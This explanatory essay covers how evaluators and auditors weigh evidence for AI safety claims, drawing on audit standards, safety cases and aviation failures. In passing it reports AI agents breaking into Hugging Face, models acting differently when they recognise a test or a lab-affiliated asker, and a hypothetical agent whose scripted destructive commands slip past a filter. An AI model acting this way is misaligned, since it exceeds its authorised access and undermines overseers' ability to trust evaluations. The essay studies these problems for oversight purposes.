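# Standards of evidence for AI safety evaluations and audits

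## What evaluators and auditors are asked to judge

A company that builds an advanced AI system usually tells the public, its customers and sometimes a regulator that the system is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. Few of these people can check that claim, so outside evaluators and auditors check it for them. They read test results, logs, policies, incident reports and anything else the company provides, then decide whether this evidence supports the claim. There is no settled standard for how much evidence is enough, or what kind. Good test scores and a complete file of signed procedures can both look like proof of safety, but experienced people disagree about how far to trust either.

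### The basic terms

A safety claim is a specific statement about a system or its developer that an evaluation or audit can support or reject. One example is "The public version of our model will not give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon." "Our model is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what would count against it. A claim can also be about the developer, for instance that it followed its own safety policy before a release.

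The record is all the evidence available to the assessor, including tests, logs, incident reports, policies and decisions. The criteria are the requirements or benchmarks an auditor judges the record against, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. The verdict is the assessor's stated conclusion on the claim, with any reservations.

An evaluation is a test or study that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An audit is an independent check of claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. An auditor may use evaluations, but also reads internal policies and interviews staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures properties of AI systems or of the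 organisations that run them. Its title refers to audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The paper requires deep, secure access to non-public information for these audits.

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves. Internal auditors use the word for the evidence-backed statements meant to produce this confidence, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this confidence. At the lower end, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the top, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do.

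### How a test result becomes evidence

To test the claim about biological weapons, evaluators might send the model 1,000 dangerous requests and find that it refuses 990. The 99% refusal rate describes only those 1,000 requests, and it supports the claim only if four other conditions hold. The requests must resemble what a determined beginner would type, including the tricks people share for getting around refusals. The tested version, including its filters, must be the one the public gets. The model must not have refused merely because it recognised a test. The ten answers it did give must be useless to someone making a weapon. The score doesn't establish any of these conditions, so each needs its own evidence.

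Even the arithmetic depends on the wording of the claim. If every request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. So the score gives decent support to "a casual request will nearly always fail" and very little to "a persistent person will fail". (Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which probably makes matters worse.)

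Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, gives the example of an AI system that solves a set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leading people to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and many other abilities that the problems do not test. The guide recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence justifies drawing that claim from the test.

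Similarly, under DO-178C, the standard for certifying aircraft software, evidence must support the particular objective for which the applicant cites it, not merely relate to it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which proposes applying this approach to AI governance, lists further conditions that even a complete file may not meet: the evidence must survive review by someone other than the person who produced it, and must agree with the project's related documents.

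Another weakness of AI records is that the pieces usually come from different people who were not working on one argument. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) builds on measurement theorist Michael Kane's view that strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot make up for weakness in another, and adds that the parts may not connect at all. Suppose one team measured refusals on the March version of a model and another firm reviewed the security of the May version. Even if both results are excellent, they do not establish that either version was both well-behaved and secure.

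### Operational and procedural evidence

Much of the disagreement over AI safety records concerns the relative weight of two kinds of evidence.

Operational evidence concerns how a system and its safeguards behaved in use, in incidents, in drills or under attack. It includes monitoring data from a live service, such as how often a filter blocked something or how the model's behaviour drifted over several months. It also includes the results of staged attacks on the safeguards, and incident reports that trace what the system did, how long staff took to notice and what stopped it. Pre-release tests are similar because they also measure behaviour, but they do so in an arranged setting.

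Procedural evidence shows whether people defined, carried out, approved and documented the required steps. Examples include a written protocol for escalating incidents, emails in which managers approved a release, and minutes of a quarterly threat review.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) gives a sample checklist for the objective that a safety case "remains accurate after the deployment of the model". A safety case is the developer's structured argument that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The checklist has five yes-or-no controls, including whether the company has designated two team members to monitor the safety case, whether it has an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, and whether it holds a check-in meeting after each release. A reviewer could truthfully answer yes to all five without knowing whether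 the two monitors had ever caught an error.

Auditors describe this gap as the difference between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. Gomez and colleagues argue that an auditor can judge the design from procedures and system documents, but needs interviews, walkthroughs and incident records to find out whether practice has departed from the documents. They cite audits of the Boeing 737 MAX, which found that people had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

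Some claims are about procedure, and only procedural evidence can support them. If a developer says that its safety committee reviewed a model before launch, a year of harmless use doesn't show whether the committee met. Reviewing documents can also reveal a bad method before anyone relies on its results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the method OpenAI had used to test whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to dangerous levels of capability. Gomez and colleagues report that METR was able to make recommendations from documentation alone. The assurance was narrow, since METR could judge whether the method was adequate but had not tested the model itself.

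Some evidence is both procedural and operational. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and keeps an access log of every request, approval and refusal. Entries with two names are procedural evidence, because they show that the control exists and that staff use it. If one entry shows that the system blocked an engineer who tried to copy the weights on their own, that entry is operational evidence, because it shows that the control worked in the situation it was meant for.

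Logs are hard to classify, and their category matters less than what a reviewer can establish from a given entry. Homewood and colleagues sort the information available to a reviewer into structural, procedural, operational and technical sources, but they put logs among the procedural sources in their discussion and system logs among the technical ones in their detailed list. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies logs as operational and field data, which under its criteria should be recent, authentic and traceable to a particular version of the system.

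The two kinds of evidence also differ in how easily an outsider can get them. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of process documents as low, and that of system logs and internal message threads as high. A developer with ordinary security concerns will therefore tend to hand over its procedures first, and an outsider's record will probably be more complete on procedures, however safe the company is.

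### Why demand for audits rose in 2026

In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field and wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they studied models' capabilities far more than how companies managed risk.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and related behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every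 place where the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing still holds, because a test at the end of development cannot prevent harm that happens earlier.

Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow AI capability improvements and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Auditors would then have to judge a new kind of claim, about the pace of a company's research. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators similar access, and six companies pledged in the White House Accord of 29 September to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*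 (2026) covers proposals in state and federal legislation as well as plans from industry. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would embed outside evaluators in the leading laboratories.

Evaluators and AI companies told NPR, in WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a single model to a whole system to several interacting agents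 adds sources of variance.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) called the existing approach to evaluation insufficient because common benchmarks have validity problems and case-by-case studies rarely scale. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology still said it was notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

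In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, ran an experiment that bears directly on the refusal test above. It gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the person supposedly asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder for evaluators to notice.

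Evaluators were also short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that it had access to OpenAI's Astra model for four business days before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Evaluators still thought their results had value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that they were among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models, and Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. But the field had not agreed on how much weight to give such results. In November, OpenAI named four organisations as embedded assessors, and researchers complained that the access was narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards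 for embedded evaluations exist, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of a standard was convenient for the company because critics could judge the programme only against what Altman had said.

### Four traditions of judging a record

The people now taking up this work learned to judge evidence in different fields. Auditors and certifiers tend to start from the criteria and check whether the record shows that the developer met each one, in a way another auditor could retrace. Safety engineers tend to start from the claim and work down through the argument, asking, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does, whether the evidence exists, whether it supports the claim attached to it, and whether each step of the reasoning has its own justification.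 Measurement researchers worry first about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Incident investigators and security testers look for failure, by reconstructing a past one or trying to cause a new one, and give most weight to what a safeguard did under pressure.

These are tendencies, and many practitioners combine them. Brundage and colleagues take independence from financial auditing, whole-system analysis from aviation, and adversarial testing from computer security. They also want auditors to attend to construct validity.

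## How auditors and certifiers judge a record

Auditors write for people who will never see the record. A bank considering a model for its call centres, for example, has to base its decision on a page or two of conclusions.

Auditors want to fix the criteria before seeing the results and show them to the reader, because almost any record can pass criteria chosen afterward. A developer whose filters stopped 93% of attacks could then set the bar at 90%, and readers would have no way to notice. Auditors also want to trace each piece of evidence to its origin, because a summary can be wrong or selective, and they keep a file of their work that an outsider could follow. An expert who reports "I spent a month with this model and I'm satisfied" may be right, and may know far more about AI than any accountant, but without such a file nobody else can check whether the work was careful.

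*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the accounting profession's general standard for work on anything other than historical financial information. It requires a file from which an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job could understand what the auditor did, what the results were and which significant judgements the auditor made. If the auditor found something that conflicts with the final conclusion on an important matter, the file must explain how the auditor dealt with it. A second auditor who reads the file may still reach a different verdict, but can find the step on which they disagree.

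### An attestation engagement from start to finish

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the company, measures something and makes a statement about it. The auditor then reports on whether the statement holds up. (In a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring, which is closer to what outside evaluators do when they run their own tests on a model.)

The developer that requires two people to approve any copying of its model's weights might assert, "From 1 January to 30 June, nobody copied the weights of our most capable model without prior approval from two authorised people." An auditor can check this assertion because it specifies the dates, the weights it covers and a condition that could fail.

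The IAASB requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the report's intended readers. "Reliable" means that different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. For the weights, the criteria would have to specify whether an automatic nightly backup counts as a copy, and whether an approval is "prior" if a manager agreed by phone and signed ten minutes later. Otherwise, two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same log.

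The auditor also has to check what the scope leaves out. A developer might ask for an opinion on only its most secure data centre when the same model weights are stored in three others. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who reports on one part of a larger subject may need to consider whether the company is leaving out more significant parts with worse results. If the company's restrictions on the auditor's work would prevent any conclusion, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

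The auditor then judges whether an error or omission is material, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people relying on the report. One copy sent to an unknown server would matter to any of them, while forty routine backups with a late second signature might not. The auditor must still consider small lapses together as well as individually. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke the tenth. The auditor cannot decide whether it complied overall by counting provisions, and may need to consider how important the tenth one is.

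The auditor works out how the statement could be false and designs checks for those possibilities. Checking that every approval form has two names on it would not reveal a copy made without a form, so the auditor has to start from the storage system's list of copies and work back to the approvals. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a check looks for things the company overstated or things it left out. The auditor must also test whether the log is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so, because an engineer who can copy weights may also be able to switch off the logging.

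Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. If the statement is correct in all material respects, the opinion is unmodified, or "clean". A problem confined to one area leads to a qualified opinion, which accepts the statement "except for" that area. If errors affect the statement as a whole, the opinion is adverse. If the auditor could not get enough evidence and the gap could affect the whole statement, the auditor disclaims and gives no conclusion. If the company deleted its logs for March, the auditor may have to qualify or disclaim even though nothing suggests that anyone broke the rule.

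The opinion also depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "the company's statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error. The threshold for a material error is the same at both levels. Limited work may consist largely of interviews and comparisons of figures, with little or no testing of controls, and the report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Readers who don't know how little work the auditor did may still find "nothing came to our attention" reassuring. An evaluator with four business days before a release could rarely justify more than limited assurance.

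### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Both standards require evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Quality means relevance to the conclusion and reliability in supporting it. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of error rises and less as the quality improves, but the PCAOB adds that more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if the 1,000 dangerous requests in a refusal test look nothing like what an attacker would type, adding 10,000 similar requests will not fix the problem.

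Auditors also have rules of thumb about reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable, independent outsider is better than evidence from the company alone, and what the auditor sees directly is better than what the auditor hears about. The IAASB prefers a record written at the time to a later recollection. Under the PCAOB's rules, asking the staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. Watching them is better, but it covers only that moment, and people may behave differently when an auditor is in the room. (Evaluators now have the same problem with models that recognise a test.)

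These rules apply to both procedural and operational evidence. Neither standard sets an amount of evidence that is always enough. The IAASB leaves the amount to professional judgement and expects evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive.

### Testing a control's design and its operation

SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies give their customers, distinguish between how a control is designed and how it works in practice. An accountant examines the company's controls over security, and sometimes over related matters such as privacy, under the attestation rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers whether the controls exist and are suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any deviations.

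For the weights, a Type 1 auditor would read the two-person rule, inspect the storage system's settings and perhaps follow one request through. A Type 2 auditor would also select copies from across the period and check that each had two approvals beforehand. ISAE 3000 similarly requires an auditor giving reasonable assurance to test whether controls operated effectively if the auditor is relying on them, or if other checks could not supply enough evidence. The profession's standards therefore don't support the complaint that auditors only read policies, although individual auditors may do so.

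Suppose the storage log shows 4,000 copies in six months. The auditor draws 60 at random and finds that every one had both approvals. If 5% of all copies had lacked an approval, a random sample of 60 would include none of them less than one time in twenty ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 had lacked an approval, that limit would rise to nearly 8%. This works only if the selection is random. Picking out suspicious copies is often a good way to find problems, but the auditor cannot project the result to the rest.

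Five per cent of 4,000 copies is 200. A company could probably tolerate that rate for late expense claims, but one unapproved copy of the weights could be a disaster. The PCAOB also allows auditors to test every item, for example when the check can be automated effectively. A script could compare all 4,000 copies with the approvals in minutes. Testing every item is probably the better method for rare and serious failures at a company whose records are mostly electronic, though it still depends on a complete log.

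Even a perfect result shows only that two authorised people approved each copy during the six months in question. It does not show that either of them read the request, or that the rule would stop a thief with two stolen passwords. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor does not conclude whether a process will keep working after the period examined.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certifiers assess an organisation against a published standard instead of the company's own statement. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrective routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on the general rules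 for certifying management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The certifier first reviews the documents and the company's readiness, then returns to check whether staff follow the system, using interviews and records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

When the company falls short of a requirement, the certifier records a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Missing minutes from one risk review would probably be minor, while a failure to ever assess the risks of a product within the certificate's scope would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but it only has to accept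 a plan for correcting minor ones. A newly certified company can therefore have unresolved minor nonconformities, which the certificate doesn't list. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, by contrast, does list the deviations the auditor found.

The certificate tells a reader that the organisation runs a management system that meets the standard, within a stated scope. As Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out, it gives no information about how a particular model performs. An organisation with excellent governance documents can still use a hiring model that produces biased results. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified developers may tolerate very different models. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions, the certifier's question is whether the company's process for finding and correcting such failures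 met the standard. (Whether certified organisations have better outcomes in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

### Internal audit at frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports. But in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered how the whole company governs its risks. They propose an internal audit function that would report to the board and examine three layers.

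Audits of the model itself, including its dangerous-capability tests and its filters, give the most direct information about danger. They are also the most expensive, and their results go out of date fastest as attackers find new methods. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance are the cheapest and most stable, but they can miss problems in the model and the systems around it. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies while known vulnerabilities went unpatched.

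Some proposed tests go well beyond checking that a document exists. In one, the auditor looks for recorded cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a release. If there are none, the company may have been lucky or very careful, or the framework may have no real effect on releases, and the auditor has reason to find out which. Another test uses cryptographic checks to confirm that the model in service is the version that passed the safety evaluation.

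Deciding how often to audit is hard because companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. They would keep annual audits for governance, audit the riskiest areas more often after a serious incident, and use automated checks for systems that change quickly. They also suggest rapid reviews for unexpected problems, but these give only limited assurance and take six to eight weeks, about half the interval between releases.

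They think the most promising staffing option is an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, partly because this lets the company keep its most sensitive material among its own staff. But the specialists may then have to rely on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. Under ISAE 3000, a company's own statements cannot replace other evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to get. Gomez and colleagues likewise think an auditor who lacks the necessary technical access should say so and offer only limited assurance.

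### Whether the machinery fits frontier AI

Brown founded BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of AI systems under ISAE 3000 and certifies AI auditors. He argues that people working on AI assurance keep trying to reinvent rules on independence, evidence and reporting that the audit profession settled long ago. He thinks a financial audit works because an independent person weighs a claim against evidence and agreed criteria, and that this does not depend on the subject being money.

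Brown's main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Brown reports that this framework worked well, but he is not a neutral judge because his firm had lobbied the Commission to choose it.

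Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, makes a related argument in *Schellman CEO*. She objects that the White House Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments its signatories promised, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai would address this with practices the profession already uses, including defined criteria, qualified assessors and independent review of their work. She accepts that auditors also need people who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them. Both authors would gain customers if lawmakers took their advice, and neither offers evidence that audited AI systems turned out safer.

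Nobody has agreed on criteria for frontier AI, and much of the evidence for this objection comes from Brown himself. In the first Digital Services Act audits, the large accounting firms could handle questions about process, such as whether a platform had a risk management procedure. But criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, so each firm built its own from the text of the law. Two firms could therefore write identical opinions after checking quite different things. Generative models are harder still to audit because the same prompt can produce different answers, and Brown acknowledges that there is no settled view on how many outputs make a sufficient sample. The IAASB also requires criteria to be complete, which means they must not omit anything that could reasonably be expected to affect readers' decisions. That is hard to achieve when nobody has a full list of the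 ways a frontier model can fail.

Defenders can reply that ISAE 3000 lets an auditor use criteria written for one engagement instead of established ones, if they are suitable and the readers can see them. If only part of a subject has suitable criteria, the auditor may report on that part alone. Brown adds that environmental and cybersecurity auditing went through a similar period of development. Some of this work has begun in AI. Desai cites a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs SOC 2 examinations with certification under AIUC-1, a scheme that tests AI agents and retests them every quarter.

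The reply works for narrow claims. An auditor could report today on who copied the weights, or on whether the released model is the one the company tested. It works less well for the claim that a model will not help a beginner make a biological weapon, because no one has agreed on what test result would be good enough. The most confident opinions will therefore tend to concern security and procedure. Desai warns that customers can mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. If the developer writes the criteria, the auditor also has to consider how much room that leaves for bias. The IAASB regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose when the intended readers helped choose the criteria.

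Practitioners disagree about how much fixed criteria help. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts. Some wanted technical standards to make the work clearer and more consistent, while others found that standards often limited the process and its results. Both views are reasonable, since fixed criteria let an outsider rely on the verdict but also limit what the auditor examines. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds a danger that the criteria do not cover must consider whether to tell the company, its board or others. Unless the gap makes the criteria unsuitable, the auditor can still give a clean opinion.

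## How safety engineers judge a record

Safety engineers start with the ways a system could hurt someone, which they call hazards. For each hazard, they ask what prevents it and how anyone knows the prevention works. Neither a clean audit opinion nor a good test score is enough to answer this by itself, so engineers judge the argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion that the hazard is under control.

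*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that has to stay accurate when its images contain a stated amount of random noise. If the classifier is part of a car, the hazard is a pedestrian it fails to detect, and someone has to explain why a test with noise is evidence about driving in fog.

A written argument gives an outsider specific claims to challenge. Without one, a developer can hand a reviewer forty reports and leave the reviewer to guess how they fit together. A written argument also shifts the burden of proof. According to *Safety Cases Explained*, testers ask whether they found problems, while the writer of a safety case has to show that the system is safe. A safety case is therefore incomplete if nobody looked for a particular failure, even though testers would have no problem to report.

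### How a safety case works

A safety case covers one system in one setting and is narrower than a company's general safety policy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying a system. Many engineers lay out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. They divide a top claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly, and they give a reason for every step. They also state the context in which the claim is meant to hold.

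Suppose a company wants an AI agent to do nightly maintenance on its customer database. The hazard is that the agent destroys customer records for good. The top claim might be "The agent will permanently destroy customer records in fewer than one job in 100,000." The context specifies the version of the model, its tools and passwords, the database and the kinds of job. The company then makes three sub-claims:

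- The agent rarely issues a command that would destroy records. It did so in 6 of 2,000 test jobs, or 0.3%.
- A filter blocks destructive commands. Testers wrote 500 of them and the filter missed 5, or 1%.
- Staff can restore lost records from backups. They failed in 1 of 20 drills, or 5%.

Records are permanently lost only if the agent issues the command, the filter misses it and the restoration fails. The company multiplies the three rates and gets $0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0000015$, or 1.5 losses per million jobs. That is well below the limit, even allowing for the small samples.

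All three reports could be accurate and the conclusion could still be badly wrong. The calculation the company needs is

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(D) \times P(M \mid D) \times P(R \mid D, M)$$

where $D$ is a destructive command from the agent, $M$ is a miss by the filter, $R$ is a failed restoration, and the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the chance that the filter misses one of *the agent's own* destructive commands. The company measured how often it missed commands that testers had typed.

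Suppose the filter reads only typed commands and the agent put all six of its destructive commands inside scripts, so the filter would have missed them all. Suppose also that the agent's password opens the backup store, so a script that wipes the database can wipe the backups too. In the worst case, the second and third factors are both close to 1. The estimate then rises to about 3 losses in 1,000 jobs, which is 2,000 times the company's figure and 300 times its limit.

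The argument lacks a reason to believe that the three safeguards fail independently. A reviewer could find this gap without running any new tests, by asking for that reason and then checking what the agent's password gives access to.

A good safety case also includes counter-evidence. If a log shows that the agent once changed a backup setting, the entry belongs in the case even though no data disappeared. The company then has to explain why the entry doesn't matter, weaken the claim or change the system. It could give the agent a password that doesn't give access to the backups and move the filter into the database, where it would check every command. Testers would then log in as the agent and try to delete a backup. They would also have to test the filter again, because the old 1% figure applies to the filter before the move.

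### Prescribed objectives and goal-based regimes

In some industries a standard lists what developers have to show. In others the operator has to work that out and persuade a regulator.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, belongs mostly to the first tradition. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives and require more independent checks. At level A, developers must trace every system requirement down through the software requirements to the code and its tests, and trace all the code back up to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains that code with no requirement behind it counts as a finding even if it works correctly. This makes sense for an aircraft because nobody has considered what unrequested code might do in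 flight.

DO-178C also separates the presence of evidence from its adequacy. The applicant produces most of the evidence, and on a project with thousands of requirements it can supply every required item without showing much. For example, a requirement might be that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The test for it sets the height to 300 feet, and the warning sounds. But a programmer has typed 400 instead of 500 in the code. The test traces to the right requirement and passes, yet a pilot at 450 feet gets no warning. Somebody has to compare the test with the requirement and ask what mistakes the test could catch.

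*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* applies the distinction between present and adequate to the documents that govern AI systems. An instruction to "review outputs before accepting them" is present but inadequate, because it doesn't specify what the reviewer should check or what to do when something is wrong. The paper's author is promoting his own framework for writing such documents, but the distinction comes from aviation and doesn't depend on that framework.

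The best-known example of the goal-based approach is offshore oil regulation. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's inquiry, Britain required the operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases. The law sets a goal for reducing risk, and each operator has to identify its installation's hazards, explain how it controls them and convince the regulator that the controls meet the goal.

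Prescribed objectives are easier to check and let an authority compare applicants. They work best when engineers already know how a type of system tends to fail. A goal-based regime copes better with new designs, and it gives the work to the people who know the system best, but those people also have the most to gain from a favourable answer. (The line between the two is not sharp. DO-178C leaves developers some choice in how they meet its objectives, and regulators in goal-based regimes publish plenty of detailed guidance.)

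The tracing in DO-178C doesn't work for a neural network, because no line of its code corresponds to a requirement. A report for Europe's aviation regulator, cited in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as statistical. The goal-based approach therefore seems to suit frontier AI better, but it also depends on a regulator with enough expertise to reject a bad argument and enough power to enforce the rejection. A country that adopts safety cases for AI without such a regulator gets little of the offshore regime's discipline, even if developers produce the same paperwork.

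### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), he gave the physical cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

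BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to a summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the Nimrod Review's figures for the work, which lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The Nimrod Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said that it missed the key dangers.

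The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to complete. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* points out that earlier incidents and warning signs should have alerted them. People who are already convinced of the answer have little reason to look for such signs. The Nimrod Review also found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports.

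In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" in the military regime. His examples included audits that looked only at process, and safety cases that were too long, obscurely worded and routinely outsourced, with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. An auditor who looked only at process could have found the Nimrod's file acceptable.

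Haddon-Cave blamed people's failure to use the safety case method rather than the method itself. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Unlike the people who wrote the safety case, he knew where the fire had started. Still, fuel near a hot pipe is an ordinary hazard, and the safety case was meant to find hazards of that sort. His account should worry AI developers because four years of work and a named independent adviser produced a document that reassured people without protecting them.

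### Independent challenge and counter-evidence

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that their writers would start by looking for danger. According to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one. A new name would probably have done little unless who checks the argument, and what they gain by finding a flaw, had also changed.

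Defenders of safety cases answer that someone must be responsible for trying to break the argument. For the database agent, a capable engineer would get the agent's password and a week to try to cause permanent loss of records in a copy of the database. The engineer should see the underlying evidence as well as the summary, and the company should have to address the findings before it switches the agent on. QinetiQ was formally independent, but the Review's account of its work describes none of these practices.

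An assessor who arrives later can check the record for signs that reviewers really challenged the safety case. A real challenge usually leads the company to drop a claim, redesign a safeguard, or write down why it rejected an objection. If months of review changed nothing, the design may have been excellent from the start, but the assessor should ask to see what the challengers tried. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk", and thinking about risk usually changes some part of a plan.

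Reviewers who challenge a safety claim may share the developers' blind spots if they trained in the same field, and no amount of searching can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Their challenge still produces evidence that could have gone against the developer, unlike a file assembled only to support the claim.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

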